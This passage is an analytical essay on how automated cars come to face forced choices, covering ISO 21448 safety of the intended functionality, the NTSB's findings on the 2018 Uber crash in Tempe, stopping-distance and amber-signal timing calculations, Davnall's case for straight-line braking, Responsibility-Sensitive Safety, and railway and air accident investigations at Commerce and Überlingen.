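This procedure fails at the first step in the parked-van case. The team has to name the malfunction that sends the car past a hidden space at 50 km/h, and there isn't one. According to the introduction to ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), the ISO 26262 series assumes that the intended functionality is safe and deals with faults that make the car deviate from it. A car that behaves as intended has no such fault, even if the intended behavior is unsafe.

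ISO 21448 covers the *safety of the intended functionality* (SOTIF), the absence of unreasonable risk from a system that works as built but is not good enough for the situation, or that people foreseeably misuse. Ploeg and colleagues describe functional safety as inward-looking, concerned with the car's own components, and SOTIF as outward-looking, concerned with what the car can perceive and how it decides. The standard takes its definition of a hazard from ISO 26262 but replaces "malfunctioning" with "hazardous", so under ISO 21448 a car that correctly follows a bad speed rule presents a hazard.

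The defect in such a car is a *functional insufficiency*. This can be an insufficiency of specification, such as incomplete rules for adaptive cruise control that let the car follow the one in front too closely, or a performance insufficiency, such as a sensor's limited range. Either can lie dormant for years until a *triggering condition*, a particular circumstance on the road, makes it cause hazardous behaviour. In one of ISO's examples, an emergency braking system on a motorway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The system was always prone to that mistake, and the triggering condition is whatever feature of this sign caused it.

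In the parked-van case, ISO's definitions make the van a better candidate for the triggering condition than the pedestrian, whom most people would probably name. The insufficiency is a speed rule that treats a hidden kerb as an empty one. The van activates it by hiding the kerb, and from then on the car is behaving hazardously. The pedestrian is part of the scenario in which the hazard can lead to harm, and ISO calls that scenario a contributing factor "but not its source".

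Treating the van rather than the pedestrian as the trigger affects the engineering, even though nobody gets hurt without a pedestrian. The developer then has a problem on every street with parked vans, and can find it without waiting for an injury. If the pedestrian is the trigger, the problem occurs a few times a year and the developer may call it bad luck.

The standard also requires a moral judgement, because ISO defines an unreasonable risk as one judged unacceptable "according to valid societal moral concepts". That judgement is about a level of risk, not a particular victim. The definition of a scenario also mentions "values", and its example of putting the safety of pedestrians before the avoidance of monetary damage ranks people above property without ranking one person above another.

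### Known and unknown scenarios

SOTIF engineers sort scenarios into four areas, based on whether the developers know about the scenario and whether the car behaves hazardously in it.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | The car passes a parked van slowly enough to stop for anyone behind it | The car passes the van at 50 km/h |
| **Unknown** | A carnival float blocks the street; nobody planned for it, but the car stops | A van with mirrored doors makes the kerb look empty, and nobody has thought of it |

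The aim is to make both hazardous areas small, and design changes shrink the known one. ISO's headings for these measures include modifying the system, restricting its functions and handing control to someone else. In the van example, modifying the system could mean a slower approach, and restricting its functions could mean keeping the car off streets with parking. Handing control to a passenger would be useless with one second left.

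The unknown hazardous area shrinks only when someone discovers what is in it. Each discovery adds to the known hazardous area until the designers fix the problem. A company whose list of known hazards doubles in a month may therefore be making progress.

Developers search partly by analysis, with methods such as STPA, and partly by testing. ISO's introduction lists simulation, test tracks, long-term road tests and the deliberate injection of potential triggering conditions. Ploeg and colleagues describe one way to generate test cases. They record ordinary driving, break it down into elementary events, and estimate how often different values of speed, distance and other parameters occur. They then draw new scenarios from those distributions, favouring the extremes, where the situation is most dangerous. Testers run the scenarios in simulation first, then repeat a selection on a track and on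 real roads.

Ordinary driving would take too long to produce forced choices. If a car has a small probability *r* of a forced choice each time it passes a van, the chance of seeing none in *n* passings is about e^(−*rn*). This falls to 5% when *n* is about 3/*r*. To show with 95% confidence that forced choices occur less than once in a million passings, a company would need about three million passings without one. It might have to start again after a major software update.

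ISO separates the *acceptance criterion*, the level of risk that counts as reasonable, from the *validation target*, the test result that would be good evidence that the criterion has been met. A developer might take the criterion from traffic statistics, such as one accident per a given number of kilometres, and the target might be a certain number of hours without hazardous behaviour.

Engineers who work like this have no reason to dismiss a contrived scenario just because it would hardly ever happen. In the case of the car on the bridge with three schoolchildren pushed into its path, a SOTIF engineer would want to know when the car detected the scuffle, whether it predicted that someone might end up in the road, and whether it had begun to slow down. If the software assumes that people on a pavement stay there, that is a weakness on every pavement in the city, and the contrived scenario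 exposed it with little effort. Frequency matters later, when the developers decide which repair comes first and what residual risk to accept.

Some scenarios, such as a child running out two metres in front of a slow car, will stay in the known hazardous area because nobody can fix them at a reasonable cost. ISO 21448 treats these as residual risk, to be compared with the acceptance criterion. But the car will still do something in the last half-second. A developer can either write a rule for this case in the *driving policy*, ISO's term for the strategy and rules that define acceptable actions, or leave the outcome to whatever the planning software computes. Leaving it to the software is also a decision, so people who want an explicit choice rule have a fair point here.

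### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had built the car from a Volvo XC90, and a safety operator sat behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, and investigators found no mechanical defect that could have affected the car's performance.

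The car was travelling at about 71 km/h, just under the speed limit. It detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was over 100 m away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane to the left |
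| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and fully in its path |

She was walking straight across the road. The software missed this because its designers had made it discard an object's previous positions whenever the classification changed, so it treated her as a new object with no history each time. They had also not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

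At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman to the right. By 1.2 seconds she was too far across for that, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than the designers allowed. They had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in such an emergency because they were worried about violent reactions to false alarms. During that second the software was to check the danger while the operator took over, but nothing alerted the operator that the delay had begun. If the permitted braking still couldn't prevent a collision after the delay, the car was to sound an alert and slow down gently. It was not programmed to brake hard just to make the impact less severe. The operator touched the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h.

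Removing the one-second delay would not have been enough to save her. The designers limited braking to 7 m/s² and let it build up by only 5 m/s² per second, so the car needed 1.4 seconds to reach the permitted maximum but had only 1.2 seconds before impact. Based on the logged speeds, it was about 22 m from her when those 1.2 seconds began. Braking immediately within both limits would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 56 km/h. The faster build-up of 20 m/s² per second that Uber adopted after the crash would have reduced it to about 37 km/h. The car would probably still have hit her, but she might have survived.

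Acting earlier would have helped more. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which kept an object's history and allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. This version recognized the woman at 88 m and began to brake more than four seconds before the original impact, and the simulated car did not hit her.

Well-designed emergency braking could also have helped, even at a late stage. The Volvo came with its own system, which Uber had switched off during automated driving because the two sets of radars could interfere with each other and the brakes could not prioritize conflicting commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its system would have started braking only 1.4 seconds before impact, but it avoided the collision in 17 variations because slowing the car gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, the car hit her at less than 16 km/h. Volvo had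 an interest in the result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. However, Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing centre, repeated the scenario on a track with a crash dummy, and the standard car either missed the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. She was streaming a television programme on her phone and had spent about a third of the driving time looking down. She would have had two to four seconds to react if she had been watching the road. Sceptics of the upstream approach can point out that the NTSB blamed the last person who could have braked.

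Most of the contributing factors listed in the same finding concern management. Uber's unit had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no manager solely responsible for assessing the risk of road tests. About five months before the crash, it had reduced the crew of each car from two to one. It rarely reviewed its video recordings of the operators, although occasional checks had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy in less than a year. The NTSB also cited decades of research showing that people are very poor at watching an automated system for rare failures. Uber could have predicted the operator's inattention from this research and from its own checks.

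The woman's behaviour was predictable as well. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks. Uber trained operators to expect this, but its software designers had left the scenario out. The city had contributed too, with a decorative brick pattern on the central reservation that looked like a footpath and led to a place where signs prohibited crossing. It replaced the bricks with rocks after the crash.

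ISO 21448 did not exist in 2018, and it applies to production cars, so Uber did not breach it. Its categories still fit the case well. The insufficiencies were in the software's tracking and prediction, and the triggering condition was a person crossing mid-block with a bicycle. The operator's inattention resembles what ISO calls *indirect misuse*, which removes a chance to correct the hazardous behaviour without causing it. Uber could have argued that watching television at the wheel was a deliberate violation, since ISO excludes deliberate acts that clearly violate the intended use. An engineer might consider that defence weak if the company's own records showed 18 earlier cases.

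In the Tempe crash, the car had harmless options for several seconds and lost them one at a time, and nobody had to choose between two victims. The crash is good evidence that earlier decisions can matter more than the final one, but this single case doesn't show how often a car runs out of harmless options on a street where the cyclist is also in the way.

### Editions and rules in late 2026

Both standards are under revision. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 remains in force, and ISO closed the comment period on a second working draft of the new vocabulary part in March 2026. The draft of *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 7*, on production and operation, still excludes the "nominal performance" of electronic systems, so SOTIF will still cover a car that meets its specification but performs badly.

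ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) replaced a provisional version from 2019. It extended the scope to all levels of driving automation and added a clause on what manufacturers must do once customers are using the system. That clause matters for the unknown hazardous area because a large fleet will meet odd situations that no test team thought of. The standard is still in its first edition but is marked for revision, and a second edition reached the working-draft stage in July 2026.

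ISO standards are voluntary, but countries that apply a UN vehicle regulation require new models to meet it before approval. UN Regulation No. 157, adopted in 2020, covers automated lane keeping on motorway-like roads without pedestrians or cyclists, so it does not apply to the street with the parked van. Under it, an activated system must not cause any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable, and it must avoid a collision if it can do so safely without causing another. These requirements come close to making the prevention claim law. They also imply that if a car could escape one collision only by swerving into someone else, the duty to avoid the first no longer applies. The UN's vehicle regulators have since worked on broader rules for automated driving, which rely on a documented safety argument and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety.

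### Components that learn from examples

Critics of these standards argue that machine learning breaks the link between specification and test. Under ISO 26262, developers link each requirement to a piece of design, then to a piece of code, and then to a test that checks the requirement, so a reviewer can follow the chain in either direction. A neural network that recognizes pedestrians has no such chain, because training adjusts millions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a requirement. When the network fails a test, engineers have no line of code to correct. Retraining may fix that error and introduce others, so the old test results provide little evidence about the retrained network.

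This is a serious objection, because careful working methods are the main defence against systematic failures, and most were developed for code that people write and read. ISO 21448 addresses it by changing what developers have to show. The standard lists machine learning as a source of hazardous behaviour that occurs without a fault, and its scope explicitly includes the insufficiencies of AI algorithms. Developers treat a wrong answer from the network as a performance insufficiency, look for the conditions that trigger it, and measure how often it makes the whole car behave hazardously.

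ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles published in December 2024, covers the development of the network itself in more detail. Developers write part of the network's specification as requirements for what the training and test data must cover. They also manage the data through its own life cycle and argue from the evidence that the remaining errors are acceptable. UL 4600, which the American standards organization UL first published in 2020, is less tied to a particular technology. It requires the developer to write a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the product is acceptably safe for its intended use, and lists the topics the argument must address.

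These documents replace the broken link with an argument from samples, which is only as good as the test data's resemblance to real road conditions. A data requirement that mentions pedestrians and cyclists but not people pushing bicycles has the same weakness as a fault tree with a missing branch. With Pai's method, which derived a permitted error rate for a network from the harm its errors could do, developers at least know how good the network has to be, but not why it makes the errors it does.

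The Tempe crash suggests a partial way round the problem. The perception software kept changing its label for the woman, the kind of error the NTSB regarded as expected in a system under development. But people had written the rules that made the error deadly: a new label should erase an object's history, pedestrians should be assumed to cross only at crosswalks unless their movements show otherwise, and braking should be delayed by a second. A reviewer reading the specification could have questioned all of these rules without knowing anything about neural networks. A requirement such as "slow down for any large object moving towards the car's lane, whatever its label" is also easy to test with traditional methods.

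That approach requires a boundary between the learned part of the system and the rules around it. Some developers now train a single network to turn camera images into steering and braking commands, which would leave a reviewer far fewer written rules to question.

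## How speed, sight and timing create or remove a forced choice

The speed at which a car passes a parked van is a written rule that a reviewer can question, and the arithmetic needed is simple. A car that detects a danger keeps its speed *v* for a reaction time *t* and then brakes with deceleration *a*. It stops after a distance

*d* = *vt* + *v*²/2*a*.

Suppose the car reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 7 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road. The pedestrian steps out 15 m ahead.

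| Speed | Distance needed to stop | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 9.1 m | Stops with 5.9 m to spare |
| 40 km/h | 14.4 m | Stops with 0.6 m to spare |
| 45 km/h | 17.4 m | Hits the pedestrian at 21 km/h |
| 50 km/h | 20.7 m | Hits the pedestrian at 32 km/h |
| 60 km/h | 28.2 m | Hits the pedestrian at 49 km/h |

Below about 41 km/h the dilemma disappears, because the car can stop in its own lane without moving into the cyclist's space. At 45 km/h, only about 4 km/h faster, it hits the pedestrian at 21 km/h, because a braking car loses much of its speed in the last few metres.

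The threshold depends on the assumed reaction time and braking. *Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) follows UN Regulation No. 157 in using 0.75 s and a maximum of 6 m/s², which lowers the threshold to about 35 km/h. The distance matters even more. If the pedestrian steps out 5 m ahead, the car can stop in time only from 20 km/h or less, and at 2 m only from 10 km/h or less. If people are equally likely to step out at any distance, slowing from 50 to 30 km/h prevents 56% of the forced choices, because it shortens the stopping distance by the same proportion.

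### What the car cannot see

Graubohm, Salem and colleagues (2023), in *On Assumptions with Respect to Occlusions in Urban Environments*, worked through almost the same case. They solved the stopping formula for the speed, which gives a limit that changes as the car approaches the hidden space:

*v* < √(*t*²*a*² + 2*as*) − *ta*,

where *s* is the distance to the point at which someone could appear.

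They apply this limit only if a pedestrian could get in front of the car before it has passed. At 50 km/h a car covers 15 m in 1.1 s, and in that time a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers about 1.7 m. A car that passes more than 1.7 m from the van will therefore not hit a walker who appears at the van's edge, although the walker could still bump into its side. This means a car can sometimes move over instead of slowing down, but in the parked-van case the cyclist prevents this.

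Graubohm and colleagues then simulated a car that obeyed the speed limit set by their formula, assuming a reaction time of 1 s, braking of 6.5 m/s² and pedestrians who walk. On a narrow street with a posted limit of 30 km/h, the car had to pass three parked motorhomes with 0.325 m to spare. It passed each one at less than walking pace and took 29.1 s to drive a stretch that otherwise takes 16.8 s. These moderate assumptions would still not have protected a running child. With extreme assumptions, including black ice and pedestrians who sprint, the trip took 76 s. The researchers had made the scenario deliberately difficult by using motorhomes, since a roof sensor could see over ordinary parked cars, but they concluded that their formula was not a suitable solution on its own.

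Official tests offer developers little help with this. Euro NCAP, the European crash-test programme, tests whether a car brakes in time when a child dummy emerges at 5 km/h from behind a parked vehicle, but not whether the car should have slowed down beforehand. An EU regulation requires automated cars to slow by at least 20 km/h before hitting a pedestrian who emerges from a hidden space. Graubohm and colleagues think this is physically impossible in some cases. The car in the parked-van case, for example, slows by only 18 km/h.

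### The dilemma zone at traffic lights

Traffic engineers have dealt with one kind of forced choice for more than sixty years. In *The Problem of the Amber Signal Light in Traffic Flow*, Gazis, Herman and Maradudin (1960) considered a driver who is obeying the speed limit when the light turns amber. The driver may be too close to the junction to stop comfortably and too far away to cross before the light turns red. They called the stretch of road where this happens the *dilemma zone*.

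Suppose the car is *x* metres from the stop line when the amber begins. It can stop only if *x* is at least *vt* + *v*²/2*a*. To get across at a steady speed, it has to cover *x*, the width of the junction *w* and its own length *L* within the amber time *y*, so *x* can be at most *vy* − (*w* + *L*). Every driver has at least one good option if the second distance is no shorter than the first:

*vy* − (*w* + *L*) ≥ *vt* + *v*²/2*a*.

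Dividing by *v* gives the amber time that abolishes the zone:

*y* ≥ *t* + *v*/2*a* + (*w* + *L*)/*v*.

For a car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), with a reaction time of 1 s, comfortable braking of 3 m/s² and a combined junction and car length of 20 m, the amber must last 1 + 2.5 + 1.33 = 4.83 s. If it lasts only 4 s, drivers more than 40 m from the line cannot clear the junction before the light turns red, and drivers less than 52.5 m away cannot brake comfortably to a stop before the line. The 12.5 m where drivers can do neither is the dilemma zone. A driver 45 m away would either stop 7.5 m beyond the line or still be 5 m short of clearing the junction when the light turned red.

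Slowing down solves the problem beside the van but not at the signal, because a slower car also takes longer to cross. Gazis and colleagues showed that, across all approach speeds, the required amber time is at least *t* + √(2(*w* + *L*)/*a*). In the example, this minimum is 4.65 s, at about 39 km/h. A 4 s amber therefore creates a dilemma zone at every steady approach speed, and only the people who set the signal can remove it.

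They also timed real signals in the Detroit area. For 15 approaches they calculated the minimum amber under several assumptions, the most lenient of which was that the driver reacted in 0.75 s and braked very hard. Even under that assumption, 13 of the 15 ambers were too short. One lasted 2.7 s where the driver needed at least 3.9 s. The researchers wanted every driver to face "a solvable decision problem". Liu, Herman and Gazis (1996) later confirmed that applying the formula at the speed limit to set the amber can eliminate the dilemma.

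Most American agencies still use some form of this model, according to *How long should a yellow light be*, by the traffic-engineering consultancy Kittelson. National guidance keeps the amber between 3 and 6 s. Many places, including Florida's transport department, split the required time into an amber, which gives drivers time to stop or enter the junction, and a short red in all directions, which lets the last cars clear it. In the example, the split would be 3.5 s of amber and 1.33 s of red. A 2020 equation extends the model to turning cars, which the original did not cover, but it has drawn objections because some of its amber times exceed local limits.

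Some signals also use detectors to keep the light green while a car is in the dilemma zone. *Driver Behavior During Yellow Change Interval* explains that this method can fail because the light changes once the green reaches its maximum length, even if a car is still in the zone.

*Yellow Change Intervals*, a fact sheet from the US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), reports that well-timed yellow lights reduce red-light running by 36–50%, crashes by 8–14% and injury crashes by 12%. This is good evidence that design can prevent forced choices, because the agencies changed only the timing and gave drivers no rule about whom to hit. However, crashes fell much less than red-light running, and some of the drivers who ran red lights could presumably have stopped, so not all of them faced a forced choice.

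### Davnall's case for braking in a straight line

Earlier measures will sometimes fail, and the car must then respond. Davnall argues that it should always brake in a straight line. Her argument applies to a well-maintained car that will hit something whether or not it swerves, as long as neither obstacle is another vehicle on the road.

Davnall starts with the tyres' limited grip, which braking and steering share, so a car that swerves brakes less and hits harder. If braking and steering together need more grip than the tyres have, the car skids, which reduces the grip further and makes its path hard to predict. It may also spin and hit something sideways. She cites British figures in which a driver's risk of death at 30 mph is 3% in a frontal impact and 25% in a side impact.

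The parked-van case supports Davnall's argument. After the reaction time, the car is about 8 m from the pedestrian. If it uses all its grip to steer, it can move about 1.2 m sideways, barely enough to miss a pedestrian in the middle of its path, and it reaches the cyclist at nearly 50 km/h. If it brakes in a straight line, it hits the pedestrian at 32 km/h. In a study she cites, a pedestrian's risk of death was more than five times as high at 50 km/h as at 30 km/h. Unless cyclists are far less vulnerable than pedestrians, braking is clearly better.

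Swerving could still be right if the people ahead were much more numerous or vulnerable than those to the side, but Davnall argues that the car cannot know this. Its sensors view a crowd side-on, so they may miss people at the back, and they cannot detect who is frail. Fetching personal data about everyone nearby would take too long and violate their privacy. People also move, and children who have run into the road may jump back onto the pavement just as the car swerves towards it.

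Davnall quotes Chatham as saying that the answer is "almost always" to brake. Her argument gets from "almost always" to "always" only if the car's lack of information rules out every exception, and it doesn't quite do so. A car that detects a dozen people ahead and a low hedge to the side may be wrong about the exact number of people, but it still has good reason to steer for the hedge. The physics makes swerving more dangerous than braking by some factor, but a large enough difference between the obstacles can outweigh it.

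Davnall's better argument is that every car of a model runs the same software, so its designers have to count the mistaken swerves as well as the useful ones. Suppose swerving would help in one emergency out of 100, and the software recognises that one but also swerves wrongly in 3% of the others. It makes about three harmful swerves for each useful one, so a car that never swerves is safer. If the error rate were 0.1%, there would be about ten useful swerves for each harmful one. These rates are invented, and Davnall offers no measured ones. Her rule against ever swerving is reasonable for software that often swerves by mistake, but it could become wrong as the software improves.

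The car can also brake and swerve at the same time. Braking and steering forces act at right angles, so they combine like the short sides of a right-angled triangle rather than adding together, as Davnall describes. With 7 m/s² of grip, a car that uses 3 m/s² for steering can still brake at 6.3 m/s². Beside the van, this would move it about 0.7 m sideways and raise the impact speed by only 2 km/h. If the pedestrian were at the edge of the lane, that might be enough to miss them. The calculation ignores the time a real car takes to start turning, so the actual benefit would be smaller.

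Davnall says her solution is sound only for a single vehicle. If a lorry is coming straight at the car, braking does little to soften the collision, and mounting a low kerb may be safer. If a tarpaulin blows into the road while a lorry follows closely behind, the car should not brake so sharply that the lorry runs into it. She calls her justification for braking in such cases incomplete.

### Rules that keep a distance in advance

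Other researchers have tried to define how much room a car must leave so that it rarely needs a last-second manoeuvre. The best-known result is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, and described in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). RSS expresses five common-sense rules mathematically: a car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly or insist on its right of way, and it must take care where visibility is poor and avoid a crash whenever it can do so without causing another.

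For the first rule, RSS assumes that the car in front suddenly brakes as hard as possible. The car behind may still be accelerating during its reaction time *ρ*, and then brakes at least moderately. The safe gap is the difference between their stopping distances:

*d* = *v*ᵣ*ρ* + ½*cρ*² + (*v*ᵣ + *cρ*)²/2*b* − *v*f²/2*B*.

Here *v*ᵣ and *v*f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *c* is the rear car's greatest acceleration, *b* is its guaranteed braking, and *B* is the hardest braking assumed for the front car. If the result is negative, the safe gap is zero.

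A car that begins to brake properly as soon as the gap becomes unsafe will not hit the car in front. Once the gap is safe again, the same reasoning applies to the next dangerous moment, so the RSS paper proves by induction that the car will never hit the one in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a computer proof tool to confirm the result for motion along the lane. The RSS paper also proves that no collisions would occur if everyone followed the rules and the assumptions held.

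The safe gap therefore depends heavily on the assumptions. For two cars at 50 km/h, with *ρ* = 0.5 s, *c* = 2 m/s² and *b* = 6 m/s², the gap is 13.6 m if we assume the front car will brake at no more than 8 m/s², and 25.7 m if we assume it could stop instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off between safety and usefulness and want regulators to set the values.

The assumptions are hardest to justify when pedestrians are hidden. The 2017 paper rejects the worst case as "over defensive" and lets a car assume that nobody will jump out from behind a parked vehicle. On that assumption, the car beside the van could keep going at 50 km/h. A later Mobileye document, which Graubohm and colleagues examine, is much stricter, clearing the car of responsibility only if, between the pedestrian's appearance and the collision, the car does not accelerate and is slower on average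 than the pedestrian. The car beside the van would fail this test, because it averages about 45 km/h over that stretch and a walker about 6 km/h. Graubohm and colleagues find the two positions contradictory. They also observe that RSS mainly aims to exclude responsibility, which is different from showing that the risk is reasonable.

Standard 2846, published by the engineering association IEEE in 2022, lists the minimum assumptions that developers must make, in a set of traffic scenarios, about what other road users may reasonably do, such as how hard they might brake. It leaves much of the detail to regulators and manufacturers, as *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) notes. *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data* (2023) derived limits for four scenarios from recorded traffic but left hidden road users for later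 work. According to IEEE (2026), an amendment to the standard in May 2026 added scenarios and types of road user.

Even careful assumptions may be incompatible. Li, Fiaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, point out that IEEE 2846 prescribes neither a test nor specific behaviour, and does not guarantee that two conforming cars are safe with each other. They prove that agents that are each safe with a reference agent can be unsafe together. For example, one car might brake at up to 9 m/s² while another is designed on the assumption that no car brakes harder than 7 m/s². Both could pass a test against a reference car that brakes at 7 m/s², and the second could still run into the first.

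RSS also has no explicit rule for a collision that has become unavoidable. In Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars* (2023), the engineer Chris Gerdes proposes that the car should do everything it can to avoid the person who created the conflict, without involving anyone else. It may cross the centre line to miss a cyclist if the other lane is empty, but it may not swerve into a car that is obeying the law. Beside the van, he and Davnall would probably both have the car brake towards the pedestrian, Davnall because swerving is risky and Gerdes because he thinks the cyclist should not be hurt because of someone else's mistake.

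### The price of caution

Slowing down adds a few seconds at each parked van, and longer ambers take time too. At a junction with two phases in a 90 s cycle, adding 0.83 s to each amber takes up nearly 2% of the cycle. FHWA warns that drivers may treat a very long amber as an extension of the green, although Kittelson says the research is not conclusive.

Caution can also cause collisions. Suppose a human driver is following the self-driving car at 50 km/h, 15 m behind, and takes 1.5 s to react. If the self-driving car makes an emergency stop and the human then brakes equally hard, he hits it at about 32 km/h, the same speed at which the car would have hit the pedestrian. Davnall considers rear-end collisions relatively mild, and people inside a car are better protected than people on foot, but she acknowledges that whiplash can be severe. She bases her comparison on physics and car design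 and does not include rates of such crashes.

Slowing down early is gentler. If the car eases from 50 to 40 km/h before it reaches the van and the driver behind does the same 1.5 s later, the gap shrinks by only about 4 m. But the car has to do this at every van, and a tailgater or a driver looking at a phone may not have 4 m to spare. Drivers who overtake the slow car may also meet oncoming traffic. A designer who wants to reduce the total harm has to count these risks and decide how to weigh a pedestrian's safety against that of the people in the car behind.

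Graubohm and colleagues do not think developers should make this decision alone. They argue that for automated cars to hit far fewer pedestrians without driving very slowly through the city, someone has to remove the roadside areas that the cars cannot see into. Otherwise, the public has to accept that some of these collisions will continue. If a city removes roadside parking, cars can keep their speed, but the people who used to park there lose their spaces.

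## What investigations of real forced choices found

Calculations about parked vans show what earlier decisions could achieve under assumed conditions. Accident investigators start from something that happened and ask what would have prevented it. Three of their cases come close to a forced choice and include a record of how someone made it. These cases involve railway dispatchers, an airline crew and a large number of AI agents.

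### The runaway freight cars at Commerce

Shortly after 11:30 a.m. on 20 June 2003, 31 freight cars without a locomotive rolled out of a siding at Montclair, east of Los Angeles, and onto the main line. Nearly all carried lumber, and together they weighed 3,881 tons. Union Pacific dispatchers could not stop the cars, but they could set the switches ahead of them by remote control. Few real events more closely resemble Thomson's case of the bystander at the switch. The NTSB's *Railroad Accident Brief*, adopted in April 2004, describes where each route led.

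| Route | What lay ahead |
|---|---|
| Branch line | A crossing with another railway's fast freight and passenger trains |
| Main track 1 | The Los Angeles yard, and a passenger train somewhere beyond Commerce |
| Main track 2 | A 93-car train with hazardous materials, including liquefied petroleum gas |
| Main track 3 | A crew moving cars, and a fuel depot further on |
| House Track 4, a sidetrack in Commerce | No trains, but a switch built for 15 mph and houses near the line |

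The choice took about a quarter of an hour. The dispatching staff did not know that the main line ran downhill most of the way, so at first they expected the cars to roll to a stop. When a colleague asked about sending an engine after the cars, the chief dispatcher said to wait, fearing a collision. At 11:50 the chief dispatcher settled on House Track 4, saying "there's no place else to go", and the general superintendent agreed a minute later. According to the NTSB, the managers knew that the cars would probably derail at the switch. They preferred that spot because it had four parallel tracks, which left a wide strip of railway land for the cars to derail on.

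At 11:58, 28 of the 31 cars derailed. The strip was not wide enough to contain them, and four left railway land and hit houses. Three houses were beyond repair and five others were damaged. Thirteen people had minor injuries, and nobody died.

Union Pacific officials gave different accounts in the first few days. One told the Associated Press that the railroad had expected the cars to derail four miles further on. Others said in the Los Angeles Times' *Train's Speed at Issue* that the dispatchers had thought the cars were slow enough to take the switch without derailing. The difference affects how the decision should be judged, because the managers knowingly risked a derailment near houses in the NTSB's version but misjudged the speed in the newspaper's. The NTSB had more evidence, including recordings of calls to the dispatcher, but its account of what the managers had expected relied at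 least partly on what they told investigators afterwards. The managers certainly knew little about the speed when they decided. The first estimate in the NTSB's account, "50 or 60" mph, came two minutes later, followed by a trackside detector reading of 86 mph.

One crew had uncoupled its locomotives and left the cars standing on their air brakes, without setting the handbrakes that the railroad's rules required. A second crew then released the air brakes before attaching its own locomotive. The siding also had no *derail*, a device that guides a runaway car off the rails before it can reach the main line, although similar places had one. In a fault tree, these conditions would all sit under one AND gate, so changing any one of them would have prevented the dilemma. The NTSB named both crews' failure to secure the cars as the probable cause, and the railroad's failure to enforce its rules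 as a contributing cause. Supervisors knew that crews had left cars unsecured at Montclair before.

Union Pacific afterwards installed derails at Montclair and at every other siding where it might store cars on a slope of 0.5% or more. It also gave the dispatchers in that office a chart of the main line's slopes, started drills for runaways, and wrote a procedure requiring staff to alert local emergency services promptly. As the NTSB describes them, none of these measures involves ranking the possible victims.

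The chart and the procedure are a second kind of upstream measure, which improves the choice but does not prevent the runaway. The dispatchers believed that the passenger train on main track 1 was about two miles beyond Commerce, but it was about 13 miles away. They also never told the local authorities, although eight minutes passed between the decision and the derailment. A resident quoted by Bridges (2003) said of the diversion, "It may have been right for them, but not for me", and did not know whether there had been time for a warning. Unlike Thomson's bystander, who can only throw the switch or leave it alone, the dispatchers also had a telephone they could have used to call the authorities.

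### Opposite orders over Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 freighter with two pilots were converging at 36,000 ft over southern Germany. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system that calculates how soon two aircraft will meet. At that height, about 35 seconds before they would meet, it orders one crew to climb and the other to descend. The controller in Zurich responsible for both aircraft had noticed the danger a few seconds before TCAS gave its orders. The German accident bureau, the BFU, reconstructed the last minute in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

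| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller orders the Tupolev to descend |
| 36 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend; the Boeing's captain obeys |
| 29 | The controller repeats his order to the Tupolev |
| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports its descent, but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |

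The Tupolev's crew had to disobey either the controller or TCAS. A controller's instructions are binding in principle, and the crew's manual prohibited manoeuvres contrary to TCAS commands. The copilot, who had no official function on that flight, pointed out that the TCAS command was to climb. The instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller then repeated his order and mentioned traffic on their right, although the Boeing was on their left. The crew kept descending, and all 71 people on the two aircraft died.

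The crew's choice was forced only in that each option broke a duty. Climbing was the less harmful option, because it would very probably have avoided the collision.

The BFU named the controller's late order and the crew's descent against TCAS as the two immediate causes. The controller would have had to give the order at least a minute earlier to keep the required separation. He was working alone at two radar stations because a delayed airliner was approaching a nearby airport and his colleague was resting. His managers had for years tolerated one controller working alone at night while the other rested. Maintenance work had also shut down the main telephone lines and the visual conflict warning on his screen. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger about two minutes before the collision and tried to call him, but could not get through.

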